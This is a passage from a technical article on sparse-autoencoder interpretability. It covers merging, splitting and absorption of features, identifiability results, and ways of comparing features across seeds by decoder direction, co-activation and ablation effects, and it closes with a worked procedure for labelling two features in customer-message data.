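| Merged feature plus one for each property alone | 0.141 − 0.041ε |

The merged feature alone has a lower loss than the two separate features until exceptions reach about 11%. With room for three features, the SAE has the lowest loss when it keeps the merged feature and adds one for German praise and one for English complaints. Exceptions therefore favor representing each property alone, but not necessarily dropping the merged feature.

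Mixing can also occur without a sparsity penalty. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studied an SAE that had one feature to represent two properties, the second of which occurred only with the first. Reconstruction error was lowest when the feature's direction lay between the first property's direction and the sum of both properties' directions. An SAE with enough features for every property learned the true directions despite the correlation. Similarly, one feature in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature SAE was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, whereas their 131,072-feature SAE had separate features for these.

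Theoretical work differs widely on how much overlap is tolerable. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a particular training algorithm recovers every feature under certain conditions. One condition is that, among the inputs with any given feature, the share that also have any other given feature is well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, this threshold was 6.25%, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as the highest co-occurrence approached it. Each input combined three features, so random pairing would have produced a co-occurrence of about 0.8%.

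For 16,384 features, the threshold is only 0.8%. Ordinary concepts far exceed it, since every picture of a dog is also a picture of an animal. But the proof gives sufficient conditions for one algorithm, so it doesn't show that other methods must fail above the threshold.

Peng and colleagues require much less. Their main theorem assumes that, for any two features, each is absent from at least some fixed share of the inputs where the other is present, and that share can be small. Under further assumptions about how feature strengths vary, a nearly optimal SAE recovers the most common features, and larger SAEs recover more of them. A second theorem covers hierarchies, such as dogs and animals. These results apply to SAEs with a nearly optimal loss and the right number of active features, which training may not find.

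The theory predicts that many features persist as SAEs grow. In SAEs for two embedding models (networks that turn a text into a list of numbers for comparison with other texts), about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in all five larger ones. This supports the prediction, but a persistent feature could still combine two properties, because SAEs of every size may merge properties that always occur together in the training data.

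### What identifiability guarantees

A set of features is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions determine it, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the features. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which the concepts are not identifiable. Suppose a network has two possible internal states, U and V, each of which occurs on half the inputs. One possible explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces U and one that always produces V. Another is that one concept is present on 75% of inputs and produces U two-thirds of the time and V otherwise, while a second concept is present on the remaining 25% and always produces V. Both explanations predict the same frequencies of U and V, so collecting more samples of these states would never show which is correct.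 Yet they differ about which concept is present when the network is in state V. Under the first explanation it is certain, while under the second each concept has a 50% chance.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same decoder directions and activations, apart from order and sign. Researchers can check this without knowing the true concepts. The paper proves that an SAE is nearly identifiable when reconstruction is accurate, the features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and the data are varied enough. These conditions rule out any two features that are always active together.

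They also prove that some sets of directions leave the activations undetermined. Two SAEs can share every decoder direction, reconstruct equally well, and still activate different features on the same input. This happens to a large extent in practice. For top-k SAEs trained on Pythia 160M from different seeds, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of features active on the same input had an average IoU of only 0.40. Allowing negative activations raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.63. On artificial data with independently chosen directions, a version with a more powerful encoder reached almost perfect agreement on both measures, so the disagreement on real networks isn't inherent in SAEs.

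Identifiability in this sense, like consistency across seeds, doesn't rule out a merged feature that every run learns. The condition that no two features are always active together doesn't rule it out either, because after the merger there is only one feature.

### Correlating two concepts on purpose

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested separation by controlling how often two concepts occurred together. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then oversampled positive sentences about science to raise the correlation between positive sentiment and science, and trained SAEs and probes on the internal states these sentences produced in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. The test set of 1,007 sentences had no such correlation. The language models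 stayed the same, so the experiment tests whether SAEs and probes can separate concepts that a model already represents separately.

For each concept, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature that correlated best with it on training data and measured its correlation with the concept on the test set. The recovery score is the average over all concepts, with 1 as a perfect score. They describe the SAEs' scores as far from ideal, and probes generally did much better. As the two concepts became more correlated, the methods held up to different degrees:

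- Linear probes and SpADE, an SAE design that allows for irregularly shaped concepts, kept steady scores up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Probes still did best overall up to 0.9.
- Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of internal states, kept steady scores up to a correlation of 1.

If two properties are each present in half the inputs, a correlation of 0.5 means they differ on 25% of them, and a correlation of 0.9 means they differ on 5%. Mueller and colleagues note that nobody can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, although in theory a couple of inputs where the concepts differ are enough. The decline beyond a correlation of 0.5 suggests that probes and SpADE need many more.

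The result at a correlation of 1 is harder to interpret. According to the description of the sampling, sentiment stayed evenly mixed in the other domains. If that was true even at a correlation of 1, the training data included positive sentences that weren't about science, so the two concepts weren't coextensive.

Separating concepts by activation also didn't guarantee separate effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered with the best feature for one concept, unrelated concepts often changed too. For ReLU SAEs on Pythia, the effect on the intended concept was on average about 0.3 times the combined effect on the unrelated ones. This ratio was nearly the same whether the correlation in the training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so that correlation can't be the main cause.

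### Splitting and absorption

The same experiment also found feature splitting, the opposite of merging, in which several specific features take the place of a general one. Most features responded to one concept, but probes typically needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as they could. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as occurring when the specific features' activation sets barely overlap and together approximately make up the general feature's set. For example, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no general punctuation feature.

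Some splitting is a form of merging. In Peng and colleagues' example, a dog is always a pet, so an SAE can merge the direction for pets with the one for dogs in one feature, and with the one for cats in another. These two features cover every dog and cat, but neither is active on all pets. With a third feature, the SAE can represent pets, dogs and cats separately.

They found this pattern in SAEs for Google's gemini-embedding-2. In each SAE, they took the feature that best matched "begins with a" and measured how often it was active on inputs with particular first letters:

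| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features covered most of the inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest SAE had both the general feature and specific ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) repeats the more common view that larger SAEs make splitting worse. The difference may come from how many features can be active at once, because the dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest.

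A split doesn't have to reflect anything in the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data built from two true features. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower training loss than the best SAE with two features, over a wide range of penalty weights.

In absorption, as with "Lily" and the feature for women's names, the general feature survives but has gaps. Suppose that lateness comes up only in complaints, and that the network represents complaints by w₁ and lateness by w₂, which are perpendicular and have length 1. A complaint about a late parcel then produces the state w₁ + w₂. The complaint feature can have an activation of 1 − δ on it if the lateness feature supplies the rest:

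(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1. With decoder directions of length 1, the activations add up to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, the same reduction as in the merger. At δ = 1, the complaint feature is inactive on every complaint about lateness. Absorption therefore lowers the loss, though training may not always reach this solution.

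Shi and colleagues report a case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. An SAE feature for words beginning with S matched a probe for that property fairly well, with an F1-score of 0.81, but was inactive on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" was active instead. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, so the "short" feature carried the information that the word begins with S in place of the general feature. Across many SAEs, average rates of this effect, called absorption, reached about 35%, although the figure depends on thresholds set by hand.

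Splitting and absorption both make the inputs that activate a feature differ from the inputs its label describes. For "short", this difference comes from the SAE's training, since the model still uses the word's first letter.

### Data that would settle the question

Researchers can't tell from an SAE's features alone whether a model separates German from complaints. They also need evidence about the network's own states. Shi and colleagues point out that networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves, in which case an SAE with a merged feature describes the network correctly.

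Researchers should start with similar numbers of German complaints, German praise, English complaints and English praise, matched for length and subject. They can train one probe for language and another for complaints on these messages, then test both on new messages of all four kinds. If the network separates the two properties, the language probe should work equally well on complaints and praise, and its score should not depend on whether a message is a complaint. The complaint probe should work equally well in both languages.

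Passing this test wouldn't show that the model uses the two properties separately. German and English messages contain different words, so even a network with random weights might pass. The researchers should run the same test on such a network as a control and intervene on the trained one. If the trained model uses the properties separately, changing its state along the language probe's direction should switch the reply to English and keep the apology, while changing it along the other probe's direction should remove only the apology.

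If the network passes both tests but the SAE has only one feature for the two properties, the SAE merged them. Retraining it on data with plenty of German praise and English complaints may separate them. If the probes fail even with ample training data, the network may not represent the properties separately, or may do so in a way that a linear probe can't detect. A failed intervention is weaker evidence that the network doesn't separate them, because the network may not use the direction the probe found.

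Some properties, such as being a triangle and being a trilateral, coincide on every possible input. Researchers can't collect examples that have one property without the other, so they would have to test the network's internal parts instead.

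## How often activations, directions and effects disagree

The views also differ on pairs of features that match by one measure but not by another. For example, two features might have nearly the same direction but activate on different inputs. If such pairs were rare, researchers could use whichever measure was easiest to compute, and the choice between the views would seldom change a result. Proofs show that the measures can disagree completely, and a few experiments from 2026 give some idea of how often they disagree.

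### Three scores for a pair of features

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues define one score for each criterion in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*. The scores apply to two SAE features at the same layer of a network, usually from different SAEs. Let z₁(x) and z₂(x) be the features' activations on input x, and let d₁ and d₂ be their decoder directions, both of length 1. Let Δ₁(x) and Δ₂(x) be the changes in the model's output when a researcher ablates each feature, and let E[…] mean the average over inputs. Then:

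direction similarity = d₁·d₂

co-activation ρ = E[z₁z₂] / √(E[z₁²] E[z₂²])

similarity of effects = E[Δ₁·Δ₂] / √(E[‖Δ₁‖²] E[‖Δ₂‖²])

All three measures are cosines, so a perfect match scores 1. Co-activation can't fall below 0, because SAE activations are never negative, while the other two can go down to −1. Co-activation also doesn't depend on overall strength, so a feature that is always twice as active as another still has a co-activation of 1 with it.

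In the company's file, G activates at 0.9 on all five German complaints, and C activates at 0.9 on four of them and 0.3 on message 4. The products of their activations add up to 3.51, and the squares add up to 4.05 for G and 3.33 for C, so their co-activation is 3.51/√(4.05 × 3.33), or about 0.96. If their directions are at right angles, their direction similarity is 0. If G changes only the logits of German function words and C changes only the logit of "sorry", their similarity of effects is also 0. The two features would then be nearly the same by activations on this file but unrelated by the other two measures.

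### Same direction, different activations

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that direction similarity and co-activation do not limit each other. In the first, the internal state varies along a single direction g with strength z. Two features both have the direction g, but one is active when z is at most 2 and the other when z is above 2. Their direction similarity is 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they are never active together. For example, one might be active on mild complaints and the other on furious ones.

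In the second construction, the state is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. One feature adds z·g₁ and the other adds z·g₂, so their direction similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1. The features rebuild every state exactly in both constructions, so accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out either kind of mismatch. But training makes the second kind less likely within one SAE, because the sparsity penalty favours merging two features that always have the same strength.

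Splitting and absorption produce milder mismatches. Suppose one SAE has a complaint feature that another SAE splits into n features with the same direction, each covering an equal share of the original's squared activation. The original's co-activation with each part is then 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.5 for four. In absorption, a more specific feature takes over a share φ of a general feature's squared activation. The general feature keeps its direction, but its co-activation with an intact counterpart in another SAE falls to √(1 − φ), which is 0.81 if φ is 0.35.

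*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, reports both the cosine and the correlation between matched features' activations, because the two "can behave differently".

### How effects combine the two

Similarity of effects depends on both activations and directions, and to a first approximation the relation is simple. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each output number changes per small change in each number of the internal state. Removing a small contribution z·d changes the output by about −z·Jd. If J is the same for every input, the product of two features' effects on an input is z₁z₂(Jd₁·Jd₂). Averaging over inputs and dividing by the sizes of the effects gives

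similarity of effects = ρ × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

Two cases show how this works:

- Two features have a co-activation of 1, but the later layers turn their directions into output changes at right angles to each other. The similarity of effects is 1 × 0 = 0.
- Two features have a co-activation of 0.3, and the later layers treat their directions identically. The similarity of effects is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and no pair with this co-activation can score higher.

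The cap of 0.3 applies even to two features that do exactly the same thing when active, because the score compares effects input by input, and the product of the two effects is 0 wherever only one feature is active. The two determiner features would therefore get a low score even though steering with them gives similar results. A low score can mean that two features do different things, or that they do the same thing on different inputs. To find out only what the features do when active, one can compare Jd₁ with Jd₂ or steer with each feature.

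The cap also depends on the dataset. On equal numbers of German complaints, German praise, English complaints and English praise, half the messages that activate G would also activate C, and vice versa. If both have the same strength whenever they are active, their co-activation is 0.5, compared with 0.96 on the company's file, even though neither feature has changed.

The later layers can change the angle between the decoder directions, so the second factor, cos(Jd₁, Jd₂), can differ from the cosine between those directions. Suvorikova and colleagues give an extreme example with directions proportional to u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The two directions have a cosine of 0.98, which is above any usual threshold. But if the later layers respond only to v, the two features have exactly opposite effects. Conversely, two perpendicular directions have the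 same effect if the later layers use only their sum.

Cosine similarity is no better at showing whether one feature influences another in a later layer. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features can together activate a third even when neither one's direction is close to the third's.

The formula relies on a constant Jacobian J, which real networks don't have. Hoang and colleagues found that hardly any features have one stable direction of effect, which suggests that J varies a great deal. When J varies, the cap becomes a co-activation weighted towards inputs on which the features have large effects, and this can be higher than ρ. The formula also relies on a first-order approximation, and ablation can be too large a change for one. Suppose that changing a state from 0 to s changes the output by s − 2s³. The slope at 0 is 1,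 so the approximation predicts that subtracting 1 from the state will lower the output by 1, but doing so raises the output by 1. Features that are never active on the same input still have a similarity of effects of exactly 0, however the later layers behave.

### Co-activation across seeds in four language models

To see which of the possibilities shown by the proofs occur in practice, Suvorikova and colleagues trained top-k SAEs from different seeds on four small language models: TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. They report both direction and activation scores for the smallest model, TinyStories-1M, using five SAEs with 64 features each. They computed the activation scores on children's stories about animals and about families.

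| Score between SAEs from different seeds | Direction | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Average over one-to-one matches | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Average for nearest neighbours | 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Features whose nearest neighbour scores at least 0.7 | 1% | 29% to 31% |

At a match threshold of 0.7, the SAEs appear to share almost no features by direction but nearly a third by activation. This exaggerates the disagreement, because 0.7 is easier to reach for co-activation than for cosine similarity. Each SAE keeps 16 of its 64 features active on every token. Two independent features, each active at constant strength on a random quarter of tokens, would have a co-activation of 0.25, whereas two random directions have an average cosine of 0. Ordinary correlation, which corrects for the features' average activation, gives 0.48 for one-to-one matches, much closer to the 0.41 for directions.

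The two columns also come from separate matchings. A feature's closest partner by direction may not be its closest by activation, so the table doesn't show how often the same pair scores high on one measure and low on the other.

Most of the study is about a method for comparing whole SAEs when their features don't match one to one. Each feature gets a weight proportional to its energy, which is its average squared activation. A program then distributes the weight of every feature in one SAE among the features of the other, with a penalty of 2(1 − ρ) for each unit assigned. It tries to keep the total penalty low, and this total measures how much the SAEs disagree. In TinyStories-1M, two features from different SAEs had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. The program assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight, so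 the first seems to have a full counterpart and the second only a partial one.

Much of the disagreement came from weak or rarely active features. In the three larger models, these features together carried about 10% of the energy on ordinary stories but accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement. The features carrying the first 50% of the energy accounted for only 16% to 29%. There are just 2 to 16 of these per SAE, and many respond to punctuation and common function words. A score weighted by energy can therefore look good mainly because the SAEs have similar features for punctuation and function words.

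The cost also depended on the text. In TinyStories-1M, it was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, and the difference had the same sign for all 190 pairs among 20 seeds. The difference didn't appear in the larger models, where the intervals for ten seeds all included zero.

These experiments all used co-activation for the costs, and none measured similarity of effects, so the relation between ρ and effects remains untested on these models.

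### Ablating a feature and its match

Li measured effects directly, in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. These models divide a picture into patches and hold a vector for each patch at every layer. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched every sampled feature one to one by direction with a feature in each of the other four. That gives 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then ablated each feature and, separately, its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's final output on 500 held-out images:

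output error = Σ‖Δ₂ − Δ₁‖² / Σ‖Δ₁‖²

A pair passed if the output error was at most 0.25. A match with exactly the same effect at half the strength has an error of 0.25, so it just passes. If R is the ratio of the effects' overall sizes and s is their similarity, the output error equals 1 + R² − 2Rs. The test is demanding because, even with the best possible R, a pair can pass only if s is at least 0.87.

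| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

The third column counts pairs whose decoder directions and encoder vectors both have cosines above 0.7, which is close to the rule that Paulo and Belrose used for shared features. Every pair that passed met this condition, but 41% of the pairs that met it in the first setting failed, as did 21% in the second and 11% in the third. So a pair that counts as one feature by direction can easily have clearly different effects.

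Chance can't explain the passes. None of 3,200 pairs per setting passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. None passed when Li kept the trained SAEs and shuffled the matches among the sampled features. One pair out of 5,120 passed in a third control, which used SAEs trained on random data with the same overall statistics as the layer.

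The size of the SAE matters, as it did for directions. In a fourth setting, which Li used to develop the test, SAEs with 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2 passed 41% of the time, and SAEs with half as many features passed 70% of the time. The layer also seems to matter, since SAEs of the larger size passed only 12% of the time on layer 6. Two differences may explain the low rate. Those SAEs had 552 features active on a typical patch, compared with 76 for the half-size SAEs on layer 11, and an edit at layer 6 passes through six more layers before the output. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. All the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so longer training might change the rates.

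A match could fail because the second SAE had split the feature into several. Li checked this by building replacements from up to eight features of the second SAE, and then from a weighted sum of all of them. The weighted sum raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 in the first setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third. Among pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or less, at most 11 failures became passes in any setting. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures, at least if the parts have to add up with fixed weights.

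### Predicting effects without running the later layers

Ablating thousands of features takes a lot of computation, so Li also tested two cheaper rules. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.96 and the encoder vectors at least 0.71. Li chose these thresholds on the fourth setting. The layer rule uses Li's formula for how much the two features' contributions to the layer differ, which comes from adding up ‖z₁d₁ − z₂d₂‖² over all patches and dividing by the sum of z₁²:

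layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

As before, c is the cosine similarity between the features' decoder directions, r is the ratio of their overall strengths, and ρ is their co-activation. The rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

| c | r | ρ | Layer error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | fail |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.14 | pass |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.51 | fail |
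| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | fail |

The pair in the third row fails even though its activation patterns match perfectly and r is 0.7, the value that makes the error smallest. A pair can satisfy the layer rule only if c × ρ is at least 0.87, so the customary threshold of 0.7 admits pairs that can't add nearly the same thing to the layer, however closely their activations match. The last row shows a difference in strength, which neither cosines nor co-activation can detect.

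Both rules did well. On the first test images, the cosine rule was wrong on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and the layer rule on 23 to 34. Most of the cosine rule's errors were pairs that it rejected although they passed. These are errors on 500 further images, for each rule and for co-activation and strength taken alone:

| Rule | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
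|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Co-activation alone | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| Strength alone | 1,102 | 594 | 328 |
| Layer rule | 42 | 27 | 28 |

For comparison, predicting that every pair fails would be wrong on 316 pairs in the first setting. Co-activation did at least about as well as the cosine rule, but it had an advantage because Li had already selected the pairs for similar directions.

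Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, which could have made it look better than it is. But it again made fewer errors than the cosine rule on a new sample of features, 32 to 38 compared with 58 to 63. It also has little room to improve, because the ablation test itself classified 28 to 46 pairs per setting differently on the two halves of the first test images.

The measures often disagree at a cosine threshold of 0.7, but seldom at 0.96 with an added condition on the encoder. Much of the apparent conflict between directions and effects therefore comes from accepting loose matches, and the remaining conflict is real but small. Li looked for pairs on which the layer rule and the ablation test consistently disagreed, found eight, and tested them on 250 new images. The two tests still disagreed on all eight, but seven were close enough to the cutoff that a different sample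 of images could have removed the disagreement. The other pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, because the later layers amplified the difference between the two features' contributions. From Li's figures, the similarity was about 0.92 between the contributions at the layer and about 0.79 between the effects at the output.

Screening pairs with the layer rule saves a lot of time. For a pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, it added about 0.01 seconds of computing, compared with 1.08 seconds for the ablation test.

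The choice of measure may matter less to someone who only wants to compare training methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranked several methods by how consistent their features were across seeds on the image model CLIP. Matching features by direction gave the same ranking as matching them by their activations on 50,000 images. An average over thousands of features can be reliable even when many individual features are mismatched, but anyone who transfers a label from one feature to another needs that particular match to be correct.

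### Directions recovered by features that never activate

Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines a different mismatch, between a feature's direction and a known direction in the network. Bal trained a small artificial network to compress 32 properties into 8 numbers. The network represented 22 of the properties, each along a direction that Bal could read from the weights, and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8 numbers. A well-trained SAE kept 4 features active at a time, and a degraded one kept 13 active.

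For each of the 22 directions, Bal found the SAE feature with the highest absolute cosine and counted the direction as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90. Bal then audited the match on 500 inputs that had only that direction's property. Bal called the match causally inert if the feature was active on none of them, in which case ablating it changes nothing.

The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features were inert in the degraded SAE, and 9% in the well-trained one. The 77% figure is misleading because it refers to 17 of the 22 best matches, and only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90. In a later run with fixed numerical settings, 18 of the 22 directions passed the threshold in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had inert matches. In the well-trained SAE, all 22 passed and 2 (9%) had inert matches.

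These five inert matches had absolute cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have removed most of them. All five occurred because the network represented two properties in opposite directions and the absolute cosine ignores sign. A network can use opposite directions this way when it has more properties to represent than numbers to represent them with. If complaints had the direction v and praise had −v, an SAE feature with direction v would be active on complaints and never on praise. Its cosine with the praise direction would be −1, but its absolute cosine would be 1, so the complaint feature would count as a perfect match for praise.

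The geometric view doesn't require taking the absolute value of the cosine, and with signed cosines, none of the five would count as a match. A better example of disagreement is a feature in the degraded SAE with a cosine of 0.924, which narrowly missed being among the 13 strongest on the relevant inputs. It was so close to the cutoff that it counted as recovered and inert when Bal ran the code on Windows but not on Linux.

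The five inert matches also show that ablation and steering can lead to different conclusions about the same feature. Ablating them had no effect, but pushing the state in the opposite direction along the same feature strongly raised the intended property. In the well-trained SAE, that property rose 203 and 310 times as much as the other properties changed on average. By analogy, a company could use its complaint feature in reverse to make a reply treat a message as praise, but couldn't use it to detect praise.

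Among the matches that activated, those with higher cosines tended to have more specific effects. The correlation was 0.86 in the well-trained SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one, so cosines were less informative in the SAE that most needed checking. These results come from one training run per SAE on an artificial network, so the percentages are weak evidence about real models.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts such as astronomy, law and beekeeping. The true directions are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from eight sentences about the concept and eight other sentences, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven had an inert match. With so few cases, the true rate of inert matches could be from under 1% to 58%. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law,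 which suggests that some of the estimated directions were poor.

### Whether labels carry over

Li planned to test whether a label for one feature also fits a matched feature when ablating either has the same effect. The labels came from outlines that annotators had drawn around objects in the images. Li named a feature after an object category if that category's outlines covered at least half of the feature's activation, both on the images used for naming and on a second set. More than nine in ten features got no name in any setting, probably because many features respond to parts, textures or positions instead of whole objects.

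The evidence from the few named pairs is inconclusive. Across the three settings, both members had the same name in all 201 named pairs that passed the ablation test, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed. Names this broad can match even when the effects differ. Li suggests repeating the test with annotations of object parts and textures.

There is less evidence for language models. Suvorikova and colleagues did not study labels, and neither they nor Bal ablated a language-model feature and its match from another seed. Li's pass rates may not apply to text, and the layer rule may not predict effects as well in a model whose later layers also determine which words to copy.

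Labels may follow co-activation more closely than effects, because a language model that writes labels from the most active inputs is given nearly the same texts for two features with a co-activation near 1. Given only the company's file, it could call both G and C "German complaints", although ablating G changes the language of the reply and ablating C removes the apology. To test this, researchers would need to label the two features in each pair independently, then check whether the labels agree more often for pairs that pass the ablation test than for pairs with equally high co-activation that fail it.

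## How to label a feature and when to share a label

Two features can match closely enough to share a label for one use but not for another, so the decision starts with what people will use the label for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses its research in a similar way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving particular problems and measuring progress empirically.

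### What different uses require

| Use | What has to match | Cost of a wrong merger | Cost of a wrong split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns in data | Activations on the data in question | One explanation hides another | One finding counts as two |
| Checking a model for a dangerous property | Activations on unusual and adversarial inputs | Missed cases | Missed cases |
| Steering | Effects, at the strengths in use | The wrong change in the output | A stronger push than intended |
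| Carrying labels to another model | Activations on shared text, then effects | A false label that others rely on | Repeated labelling work |

These recommendations are inferences from the experiments on each criterion, and none of the studies makes the whole comparison.

Suppose an analyst looking for patterns finds that C's activity predicts which customers leave. G predicts this equally well on the ten filed messages. If the analyst merges the two under "complaint", the company may spend money on handling complaints when the real problem is that it has no German-speaking staff. Wrongly keeping the labels separate would mostly waste some reading time, so it is better to keep both during exploration.

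In a safety check, both mistakes lead to missed cases. Someone who merges G and C and then monitors only G will miss every English complaint. Someone who treats five fragments of one concept as five concepts, and monitors only the one with the best label, will miss inputs that activate only the other four. Raising an alarm when any plausible fragment is active is usually safer and doesn't require deciding how many concepts there are, but it causes more false alarms. Five features that are each wrongly active on 1% of harmless messages could together flag up to 5% of them.

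For steering, two features with the same direction are interchangeable, whatever activates them. Giving G and C the same label would be a mistake, because someone who wanted an apology might get German instead. Giving separate labels to features with nearly the same direction can also cause trouble. Someone might steer with both at full strength, which would move the model's state about twice as far as intended and could make its text incoherent.

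Reusing a label in another model needs the most caution, because people will rely on it without seeing the original evidence. In the SharedSAE experiments, scores based on inputs agreed closely between models, but scores for effects did not. A label's description of inputs is therefore safer to reuse than its description of effects, which needs a new test in each model.

### A procedure, applied to G and C

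1. Choose the use, the domain and the threshold before looking at any results.
2. List the labels that fit the activation set, including dull ones.
3. Write inputs on which those labels disagree.
4. Count each label's misses and false alarms.
5. Ablate the feature where it is active, and steer with it where it is inactive.
6. Merge the features, separate them, or keep a disjunctive label.

Most of these steps have a source. Huang and colleagues wrote new texts to test labels, Oikarinen and colleagues showed why a score has to penalise both kinds of error, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the best results from combining inputs with effects. The order of the steps and the rules for the last one are inferences.

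Besides "German", "complaint", "German complaint" and "German or complaint", some duller labels might fit messages 1 to 5. The five messages could be the longest in the file, or the only ones that mention a delivery. The analyst therefore writes 200 new messages, 50 of each kind, and matches the four groups for length and subject. Suppose that the features are active above the threshold on this many of them:

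| New messages (50 of each) | G active | C active |
|---|---|---|
| German complaints | 50 | 48 |
| German praise | 49 | 1 |
| English complaints | 0 | 45 |
| English praise | 0 | 2 |

A miss is a message that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, and a false alarm is a message that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label. The next table gives misses as a share of the messages that fit the label, and false alarms as a share of the messages that don't.

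| Label | G: misses | G: false alarms | C: misses | C: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1% | 0% | 51% | 47% |
| complaint | 50% | 49% | 7% | 3% |
| German complaint | 0% | 33% | 4% | 32% |
| German or complaint | 34% | 0% | 37% | 4% |

"German" is the best label for G, and "complaint" is the best label for C. An analyst who counted only misses would have chosen "German complaint" for both features, because a narrow label leaves few chances for a miss.

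The remaining errors should also be examined. If the five English complaints that C missed are all sarcastic, the label should exclude sarcastic complaints. A feature with a good label isn't necessarily a good detector. Suppose only 5% of the company's messages are complaints and the error rates stay the same. Among 1,000 messages, C would be active on about 46 of the 50 complaints and about 28 of the other 950 messages, so nearly four in ten of the messages it flagged would not be complaints.

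Next, the analyst ablates G and C separately on the 50 German complaints. Suppose ablating G switches 46 of the replies to English and leaves the apology in 49, while ablating C removes the apology from 44 and never changes the language. Ablating other features of similar strength, as a control, changes almost nothing. G and C differ in both their inputs and their effects, so they get separate labels.

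Merging the two features would have required evidence that no kind of message reliably activated only one of them, and a low upper bound on how often they disagreed among fresh messages that activated at least one. If the use depends on the features' effects, those would have had to match too. With many pairs to compare, Li's layer rule could screen out poor matches first, although Li tested it only on image models.

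A disjunctive label such as "German or complaint" suits a single feature that is active on German praise and on English complaints but not on English praise. An analyst who cannot get messages with only one of the two properties should instead write something like "German, complaint or both: not tested apart". The first label implies that an English complaint will activate the feature, while the second leaves this open. Printing both as "German/complaint" in a directory would lose this distinction.

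EleutherAI, a research organisation, describes a more demanding test for a whole set of labels. A language model predicts the features' activations from their labels alone, and these predictions replace the output of the SAE's encoder while the original network runs. If the labels fully described the activations, the network would behave almost as before. But labels that give the same predictions on all the test text could still score equally, so this test also needs inputs on which their predictions differ.

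### What a label should record

Most of this information is too long for a label. A directory can show the short label and keep the rest in a record behind it, which for C might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Short label | complaint |
| Domain | Customer messages in German and English |
| Source of the feature | Network, layer, SAE and seed |
| Threshold | 0.1, using the highest activation among a message's tokens |
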